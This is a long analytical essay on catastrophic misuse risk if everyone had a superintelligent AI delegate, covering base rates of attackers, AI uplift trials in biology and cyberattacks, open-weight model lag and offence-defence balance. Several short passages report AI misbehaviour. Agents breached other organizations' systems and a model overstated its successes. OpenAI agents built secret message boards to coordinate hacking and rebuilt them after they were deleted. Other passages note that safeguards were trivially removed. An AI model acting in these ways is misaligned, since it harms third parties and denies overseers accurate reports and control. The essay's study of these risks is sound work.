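Neither model explains who the willing people are. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) imagines a world in which everyone has a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to want to die and want everyone else to die too. Most states and political terrorists don't meet this condition because they want to change the world, not end it. Torres found no notable group that did. For example, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997, believing that a spacecraft would collect them, but they attacked nobody.

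Torres worries more about lone individuals. Torres thinks the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed the button, and that James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and demanded that people stop having children, plausibly would have too. These are guesses about what violent people would have done with a power they never had, and killing classmates out of revenge does not prove a wish to kill strangers on other continents.

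Extinction is also too strict a test for Bostrom's hypothesis, because killing 15 per cent of the world's people would count as devastation, and an attacker who expected to survive could do that. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguished four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a worldwide war, and causing extinction. Achieving any of them could amount to devastation.

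Aum Shinrikyo had the third aim. The cult taught that its members and people "with great karma" would survive a coming Third World War, and it carried out its sarin attack to help bring that war about. Because it expected survivors, it would fail the doomsday-button test, but it is the best evidence that an organized group can want a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale. The formula counts the whole cult as a single attempt, though the cult had much more patience and money than a loner could have.

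Counting people who say that humanity should die out would greatly overstate the threat. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) include the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement among groups that have openly called for extinction, but Torres notes that it rejects violence and coercion. Still, the share of willing people could grow. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, people commit atrocities for fun in AI-simulated worlds until the wish to destroy humanity becomes common. In a scenario from Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, persuasive AI makes it easy to recruit skilled people for mass killing. Neither scenario is evidence that the share will grow. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic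 terrorism, particularly biological terrorism, though the evidence is thin for AI-enabled coordination, the most uncertain pathway it considers.

### Airline pilots as a rough base rate

A pilot alone in an airliner's cockpit has something like a small version of Torres's button, since he or she can kill everyone on board. Intersec's *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides* cites an industry estimate of 601 million airline flights between the start of 2004 and June 2022. Investigators attributed two airliner crashes in that period to a pilot's deliberate act, one in Namibia in 2013 that killed 33 people and the Germanwings crash of 2015 that killed 150. Some officials suspected that a pilot also deliberately caused the disappearance of a Malaysian airliner in 2014 and a crash in China in 2022.

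If each flight had two pilots and each pilot made about 200 flights a year, which is a rough assumption, those flights add up to about 6 million years of work by pilots. Two to four crashes in that time is a yearly rate of one in 3 million to one in 1.5 million per pilot. At that rate, 8.2 billion people would make 2,700 to 5,500 attempts a year, not far below the 8,200 that follow from Bostrom's guess.

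The agreement is partly luck. Airlines select their pilots carefully and doctors examine them regularly, so the general population might be more dangerous. But crashing a plane takes minutes, and the passengers may die only because they are on board when the pilot commits suicide. Someone who set out to kill a billion people would have to want those deaths, and keep wanting them through months of preparation. Insurance Journal (2022) cites surveys in which 4 to 8 per cent of pilots said they had contemplated suicide, about the same as in the general population. So even among people who control a lethal machine, very few of those who contemplate suicide kill others in the process.

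One in a million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of people willing to kill a planeload of people, but it is probably too high for those willing to kill a billion. A residual a hundred times smaller would still contain 82 people, and if they all had unrestricted delegates and succeeded once in a thousand attempts, the yearly risk would be 8 per cent. They would also be harder to find without accusing even more innocent people.

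The history of biological terrorism can't show how many people are willing to attack, because attacks could be rare either because few people want to carry them out or because few can. According to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, most participants in a Swiss project on such misuse rated the risk as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Some pointed out that many of the tools had existed for years, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 were the only large-scale misuse of research. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of attacks to technological limits and assumes that many people would attack if they could. Giving everyone a superintelligent delegate would add little danger if few people are willing to attack, but a great deal if the post is right. The pilots already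 have the means to attack, so their record mainly measures motive, and it suggests that the willing share is very small but not zero.

### Attempts that depend on one another

The calculations so far treat attempts as independent, but one attack could inspire others. Bostrom expects that after one attack everyone would see mass destruction as something a person could do. The Columbine killers wanted an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. If each success inspired half a further success on average, the total would double, and if it inspired one or more, attacks would multiply until something stopped them. Imitation would matter most if each attack killed a million people, because devastation would take many such attacks. It would hardly matter for a pathogen that killed billions, because one release would be enough.

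A different kind of dependence could greatly reduce the risk. People with similar delegates would probably receive similar designs, which would work for everyone or for no one. If each of 8,200 attempts in a year had a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of success, at least one success would be almost certain. If all the attempts instead relied on a shared design that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the risk would be 0.1 per cent however many people tried. The average number of successes is the same in both cases.

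Reality would fall somewhere between the two, since people differ in skill and equipment even when they follow the same instructions. But much of the uncertainty about delegates is the same for everyone, namely whether a recipe for ruin exists and whether one person can carry it out. The number of willing people doesn't affect either question. It matters only if a workable recipe exists, and then even a small residual of willing people is probably enough.

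### People who mean no harm

Torres argues that far more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would do so on purpose. Even professionals in closely regulated laboratories make such mistakes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with the dangerous H5N1 strain. Sotos caught the flu that spread around the world in 1977 and 1978, which he attributes to a strain preserved in a laboratory. Torres worries about what would happen if perhaps hundreds of millions of hobbyists handled dangerous microbes with almost no supervision.

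Carelessness isn't the only way that well-meaning people do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action that affects the rest. If everyone follows their own judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should, because the person who most overestimates its value is the one who acts. If a harmful action can be taken by any of N people, and each independently has a probability p of wrongly deciding in its favour, the chance that somebody takes it is

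1 − (1 − p)^N

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is a standard example. Suppose a scheme to cool the planet would ruin harvests across several continents, and each actor able to carry it out has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging it and going ahead. If five states can do it, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent. With 200 states it is 87 per cent. If delegates made the scheme cheap enough for 1,000 private enthusiasts, it would be above 99.99 per cent. To reduce the risk to 1 per cent, each enthusiast could have no more than about a one-in-100,000 chance of error. If all 8.2 billion people could do it, the limit would be about one in 800 billion.

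*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to the paper, defends people who act without general consent. It points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their remedy of having individuals defer more to the group. The objection is strong for ordinary decisions, where society can correct a mistake and lone dissenters have often been right. It is much weaker for an action that could kill a billion people, because the good done by past dissenters can't compensate for an error that nobody can undo.

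A superintelligent delegate would also be a much better adviser than most people have now. Careless principals, unlike malicious ones, don't want the disaster, so a loyal delegate would presumably warn them that the scheme would ruin the harvests, and most would stop. Similar delegates would tend to reach similar conclusions, which would further weaken the unilateralist's curse, since it depends on people judging differently. The remaining danger would come from errors shared by all the delegates, which might lead millions of people to make the same mistake, and from principals who ignored the warning. Those principals wouldn't need to hate anyone, so they might well outnumber the apocalyptic residual.

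## What tests and incidents show about AI and individual destructive power

Researchers test harmless substitutes for some of the steps in a mass murder, because no ethical experiment can measure how often a would-be mass murderer with an AI delegate would succeed. They give an AI to some volunteers, allow others only the internet, and call the difference in performance "uplift". To study cyberattacks, they can let an AI attack a simulated network by itself. The AIs tested are large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they fall well short of superintelligence.

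### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether LLMs help beginners with practical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant experience worked alone on tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

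Three of the five tasks made up the core of the process, and completing all three was the main measure of success. Only 4 of the LLM users (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with 5 of those without LLMs (6.6 per cent). But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The organizers had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with LLMs and 18.8 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

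LLM users did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with LLMs and 55.3 per cent without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, the only statistically significant difference in success on any task. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, which suggested that an LLM makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs make success less likely, to 2.62.

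An attacker has to get through many steps, so a gain of that size could matter. In the earlier example of ten steps with a 26 per cent chance at each, multiplying every chance by 1.42, the trial's estimate, would make overall success about 33 times more likely. Using the two ends of the interval instead would give anything from a twentyfold fall to a 15,000-fold rise, so the trial can't establish how much LLMs would help over a long chain. The gains may also not multiply fully from step to step. Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.32 for completing the core sequence, whereas three separate gains of 1.42 would have multiplied to about 2.9.

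Surprisingly, more than half of the people without LLMs learned from web pages and videos how to grow cells, a skill that biologists usually learn from a mentor. About one in 15 of them finished the whole core sequence. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so they weren't average members of the public. The organizers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker would have no eight-week deadline. LLM users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the organizers tracked, and some of them might have finished with more time.

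### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people thought the benefit was small because the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Some of the trial's findings fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, and heavy LLM users were no better at growing cells than light users. LLM users also lost confidence in the tools over the weeks, while people without access became more confident that LLMs would have helped.

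Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute the lack of uplift partly to the LLMs' advice. For this joint project of the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them before doing any practical work. The original trial had recorded 56 LLM users as asking for the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the others had failed at the practical work. The notebooks showed that many had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

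If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the older models handled badly worded questions much worse. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift.

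Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. They base this on some 60 years of collective experience rather than a trial, and experienced people may forget how hard the basics once were. The trial gives both sides some support, because beginners learned one basic skill quickly but more than nine in ten of them failed to complete the sequence.

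Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The AI company Reflection has started some, but its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only a small exercise on paper, in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither its own model, Beam, nor the open-weight model Kimi K3 gave the beginners material help. It also conceded that the sample was small, that one result was an outlier and that the study was not statistically significant. Such a weak study can't rule out material help. It was meant to test whether Beam would be more dangerous than Kimi K3, a reasonable question for a company deciding on a release. But if every developer compares its model with the best one already available, the general level of danger can keep rising while each release looks harmless.

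LLMs help beginners far more when the task needs only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without LLMs on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the laboratory trial and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Differences in the models and tasks may explain some of the gap, but a gap would be expected if LLMs mainly supply information.

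### Help for trained biologists

People who already know biology seem to get more out of current models than beginners do. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two forms of one model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has filters that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it.

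Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether Mythos 5 has reached this threshold, and takes precautions as if it had. A model reaches the second, which covers new weapons, if it can replace the rare specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 falls short of this, though it calls the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thinks the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

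In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an LLM specialist for 16 hours, using Mythos 5 to design a defence for a crop against an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts on plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the expert teams. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but every team had the model, so nobody measured the time saved directly. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that Mythos 5 can make up for a missing specialism in someone who is already a biologist.

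Anthropic also asked five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced LLM user, to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in obtaining and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps. The model was poor at generating original ideas, and it often identified a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. Nobody tested the designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic can't tell whether any would have worked.

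Anthropic found that the chemistry experts who already knew more got more from the model. A model that makes a general biologist as useful as a specialist increases the number of people who could do harm, but the people it adds are trained professionals, whom Amodei considers unlikely to want mass murder. A model would weaken that protection only if it did the same for people with no training, and there is much less evidence of that.

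### Attacks on computer networks

AI has advanced faster in cyberattacks, partly because the whole job can take place on a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked this since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 could do the work of an apprentice with less than a year of experience. By 2025 they were starting to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

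AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes one called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines, and the AI has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

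The ranges have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that completes one has shown that it can get through a badly guarded network, and many real networks are badly guarded, but this doesn't show that it could get into a bank whose staff were watching. Any break-in is also still far from causing 1.2 billion deaths.

Real attackers have used AI too. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Some security experts objected that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check, and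 that hackers had long automated much of this work. Anthropic itself reported that Claude's output had overstated its successes and included login details that didn't work. Even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate, the attackers were a skilled group with state backing, and the AI mostly saved them labour.

AI agents can also cause harm without a malicious person directing them. In 2026, AI companies' own agents reached other organizations' systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions one case, OpenAI's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. However, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

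### How long a capability stays in a few hands

Anthropic could offer one model in two forms because it runs the model on computers under its control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, so a dangerous capability stays with a few companies and their chosen customers for roughly as long as open-weight models take to match closed ones.

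Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag in May 2026 by comparing models on an index that combines many tests. AISI estimated it from 70 short cyber tasks and its ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later estimates, one for cyber skills and one from a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| What the test measures | Published | How far open-weight models lag | Source |
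|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attacks | July 2026 | almost 7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, combined index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber skills for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. However, AISI and Epoch use different tests, and the October figure is closer to AISI's earlier estimate. Cost is hardly an obstacle. A long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with the closed models that AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

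The true lag may be longer. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with tests whose questions are private, and argues that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive tasks.

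Doubling AISI's upper figure gives a lag of 14 months, still much less than the several years for which Bostrom expects some dangerous inventions to remain usable only by specialists. A capability also spreads unevenly during those months, because skilled people, many of them defenders, will learn what a new open-weight model can do before most others have heard of it.

The delay may be even shorter in biology. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found the open-weight models it tested "quite comparable" to the best closed ones. Removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, and that the whole chain of steps is very hard to test.

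### From present models to a superintelligent delegate

A superintelligence presumably wouldn't make several of the mistakes seen in these tests, such as recommending the wrong DNA or knowingly carrying out a flawed plan without objecting. It would also need less from the person using it. Zhang found that LLMs working alone often did better than the beginners they were supposed to be helping, so the human sometimes limited the result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

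Models are also getting better at physical work. The review of AI and biosecurity mentions LLM-driven systems that planned and carried out laboratory experiments on their own. Epoch AI found that the best score on the furniture test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. This improvement is relevant to whether a delegate could watch through a pair of glasses and correct an amateur's mistakes, although a mistake is far more likely to ruin a cell culture than a bookcase.

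These tests show less about the obstacles that would remain for a delegate with perfect knowledge. The laboratory trial supplied the materials, and the exercises on paper ended before anyone had to make anything. Anthropic discounts its own model's high scores partly because AI tends to do worse in real settings than on well-defined tests, and a covert attack would be a harder setting than most. Today's results are therefore a good reason to expect the knowledge barrier to keep falling, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a person with a superintelligent delegate would get past the physical barriers. The lack of an AI-enabled mass killing so far proves little, because the most capable models have been available for only months and few people are willing to carry one out.

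The volunteers and models in these tests also had no opponents, but if everyone had an AI delegate, an attacker would face billions of other people's delegates. Both sides already use AI in cybersecurity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

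## Whether the defenders' delegates can cancel out the attackers'

Outnumbering attackers helps a great deal against some attacks and hardly at all against others. People who want everyone to have a superintelligent delegate generally accept that some users will try to do harm, and they expect everyone else's delegates to stop them. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, as Bostrom guesses, each attacker would face 999,999 people who also have superintelligent help.

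### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In his letter of 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has far more money and skill than the other. He reasons the same way about cybersecurity and business. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everybody had one, people would use them to strengthen every system. One business with superintelligence would beat all its competitors, but the economy would be more dynamic if every business had it.

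In each of these cases, something besides equality between the parties limits the harm. A plaintiff has to notify the defendant, a judge enforces the rules, and the loser can usually appeal. A business that is losing customers has some time to respond, and at worst it closes. The owners of a hacked system can usually repair it. None of the examples involves an opponent who attacks without warning and kills people, so they don't show that equal delegates would protect anyone from such an opponent.

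Zuckerberg also argues against relying on a single, carefully designed AI to keep everyone safe. People's values conflict, so any such AI would have to put some values above others, and he concludes that "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence." This argument is convincing about questions such as how to raise children or spend taxes, but much less so about mass murder, which nearly everyone opposes. A ban on helping to start pandemics wouldn't require anyone to settle what makes a good life, and Zuckerberg himself accepts that agents need some legal and safety boundaries.

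His plan for dealing with criminals and terrorists doesn't depend on equal delegates either. He points out that police and armies already have more weapons and better intelligence than private citizens, and writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". With AI, he expects them to run the same models on more computing power and sometimes to have better models. So in his account, governments and large companies would do much of the work of stopping attackers, a more familiar arrangement than millions of citizens' delegates holding one another in check.

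He is least sure about biological and chemical weapons, and calls for "additional humility" because history is a poor guide to how likely such attacks are. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done much damage, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. He wants governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials and to approve new treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

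Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle "a harm we can’t iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. This is a serious gap. Waiting for harmful examples makes sense when a society can survive the first few and learn from them, but the first release of a doomsday pathogen might kill a billion people. The lack of profit in biological attacks also wouldn't discourage the apocalyptic residual, who aren't motivated by money.

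Platformer compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*. One family rules brutally while it has nearly all the dragons, and when the family splits and both sides have dragons, a ruinous war follows. Nobody in the story suggests making people safer by giving everyone a dragon. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an AI can repair software and design vaccines, while a dragon can do little to protect people from other dragons' fire.

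Critics have also questioned Zuckerberg's motives. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, finds that the policy proposals closely fit Meta's commercial interests. One columnist quoted in The Week's *Meta* thinks Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one. Chan and Ortutay (2026) point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the letter appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. These are reasons to read the letter warily, though an argument that serves Meta's interests can still be right.

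### Naam and the printing press

The computer scientist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from history. In *Plural AI* (2026), he says that AI is more like the printing press, the internet or the mobile phone than like nuclear weapons. He quotes a papal bull of 1501 in which Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and said the Church therefore had to control the presses. Naam says Alexander was right to fear for the Church, whose monopoly Martin Luther soon used the press to break, but not for the world. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and he fears concentrated power more than he fears AI that everyone can use.

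He thinks wide access is the best way to give people the tools to secure their own systems, and he would like people who develop and use different AIs to check one another with them. He admits that software break-ins will probably get worse in the near term because attackers adapt quickly, but he expects defenders to win eventually. He also notes that many attackers already use closed commercial models by getting around their safeguards, so keeping models closed doesn't keep them out of criminals' hands.

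In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam contrasts this "plural" world with a "singleton", a single all-powerful AI built by whoever gets there first. He accepts that a plural world will have accidents and malicious use, as happened with every earlier technology, but says that nearly all those technologies improved people's lives overall. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who would restrict access, asking for "extremely strong evidence (not just hypotheticals)".

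Naam's account of the past is compatible with Bostrom's urn, from which people have so far drawn only white and grey balls, because their record would be just as good until the day they drew a black one. His standard of evidence is also hard to meet in this case, because the strongest evidence for a recipe for ruin would be a working recipe, which nobody could safely publish. But there is a lot of evidence for his own fear of concentrated power, which caused some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century, whereas nobody has yet caused one with a recipe of this kind.

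Naam said that to change his mind, he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That test doesn't fit a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a person uses the AI and the harm can fall far short of extinction. Naam would presumably stop favouring wide access if delegates were helping a few fanatics kill a billion people, even though this wouldn't meet his test. His disagreement with Bostrom therefore seems to be mostly about whether defenders could prevent such attacks.

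### How the balance changes with scale

International relations scholars call the relation between attackers' and defenders' costs the offence-defence balance. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it for war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the ratio is three, an attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender. For mass destruction, the corresponding ratio is the cost of causing a given harm divided by the cost of preventing it.

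Universal delegates would give both attackers and defenders an enormous amount of skilled work for very little money. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws to study what happens when both sides invest more. In both models, further investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

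The cyber case is easy to see in a simplified calculation. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. Attacker and defender both search for them, each with the same chance p of finding any particular flaw, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, and the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20

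| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

The two sides are equally skilled in every row of this table. When both are fairly bad, better tools help the attacker, because the defender still leaves plenty of flaws to find. When both are excellent, the defender has already fixed nearly all the flaws. If cybersecurity works roughly this way, moderately capable AI could make people less safe and superintelligence could then make them safer, which is also what Naam expects.

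But the calculation assumes that every repair reaches every machine immediately. If both sides find 99.9 per cent of the flaws but each repair has a 5 per cent chance of never reaching a given machine, the attacker gets into about 65 per cent of the machines instead of 2 per cent. Superintelligent defenders would gain little from finding flaws if their repairs were not installed.

### A thousand defenders for every attacker

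Suppose each attacker faces a thousand defenders, each with a 1 per cent chance of noticing the attack, and any defender who notices can stop it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent, so the attacker almost always fails. Finding a flaw in a widely used program is similar, since one person's discovery can protect everybody.

Now suppose that each of the thousand defenders guards a different building and keeps intruders out 99 per cent of the time. The attacker needs to get into only one building and can tell which defender has failed. The chance that every defender succeeds is again 0.99^1000, so the attacker almost always gets in. There are as many defenders as before, and each is far more reliable, but every one of them has to succeed.

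Both calculations treat the defenders as independent, but delegates may not be. If they were all copies of one model, and there was a 10 per cent chance that this model couldn't recognize a certain kind of attack, a thousand copies would do no better than one. An attacker using the same model might not think of the attack either, but only one attacker anywhere would need to.

Even good defences might not be enough. If there were 8,200 attempts a year and one in a thousand succeeded, there would be about eight catastrophes a year. If defenders stopped 99 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would still be about 8 per cent. To bring the risk below 1 per cent, they would have to stop 99.9 per cent of them.

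Craig Kaplan, an AI researcher, has designed a system meant to turn greater numbers into an advantage. *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (Kaplan, 2024) describes a network in which millions of people and AI agents solve problems together. He argues that nobody needs to understand how each agent works internally, just as a society governs people's behavior without inspecting their brains. The agents would use a shared set of explicit rules that people could audit, and the human participants would vote on the system's ethics. He says the design includes ways to police bad agents that are faster and more intelligent than people.

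In the podcast debate *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira reports that Kaplan puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. Kaplan thinks personal superintelligence for millions of people would lower it to 1 per cent or less, and networks of superintelligences to 0.01 per cent or less. These numbers are goals, not measurements. Kaplan concedes that nobody knows the true probability, and he calls his survey of visitors to his website "bad data".

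Kaplan's network could police only the agents on it, and anyone planning a massacre could run an open-weight model on a private computer instead. The network would also have to be ready for a determined opponent. Shapira asks what would happen to peaceful "stoner" AIs if one "Caesar" AI wanted to conquer the universe. Most people's delegates would be like the peaceful ones, planning holidays and filing tax returns, unless their principals had asked them to prepare for an attack. Kaplan himself expects that the first superintelligent system may improve until it dominates its competitors, which would leave no balance between delegates.

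The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes a similar hope held by the researcher davidad. He expects rogue AIs, but also large numbers of well-behaved ones, which could prove things to each other mathematically and form a defensive coalition. But he has in mind AIs with bad goals of their own, and a delegate that faithfully serves a murderer isn't rogue in that sense. To recognize it, the coalition would have to know what the delegate's principal was planning.

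AIs may also cooperate when people expect them to monitor each other. According to Platformer, OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards, used them to coordinate their hacking during a test, and rebuilt them after OpenAI found and deleted them. Zuckerberg wants several leading laboratories whose models have different values. Those models might collude less often than agents from a single company, but nobody has tested this with anything close to a superintelligence.

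### Four kinds of attack

How much the defenders' delegates could do depends on who moves first, how fast a defence can spread, whether one successful attack is enough to cause devastation, and whether people can undo the damage. These factors differ greatly between software, shared infrastructure, drones and pathogens.

| Target or weapon | Who moves first | How fast defence spreads | Is one success enough? | Can people undo the damage? |
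|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Either side | Hours to copy, often months to install | No | Mostly, from backups |
| Shared infrastructure | Usually the attacker | Years | For a region, perhaps | Partly, over months or years |
| Drones | The attacker | Site by site | No | Buildings, but not lives |
| Pathogens | The attacker | Months or longer | Possibly | No |

The balance-of-power argument is strongest for ordinary software. A developer can use a superintelligent delegate to search its code for flaws before releasing it, and so before any attacker can. Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source programs have proved more secure because more people can find their faults. He expects superintelligence eventually to make most code "verifiably secure", meaning mathematically proven to do what its specification requires. Such a proof can't help if the specification is wrong or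 somebody is tricked into giving away a password.

The main delay in fixing software flaws is installing the fix. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry struck two months later and infected more than 200,000 computers, many of them belonging to organizations that hadn't installed the fix. A delegate that updated its principal's devices overnight would remove much of this delay, so giving one to everybody would help here.

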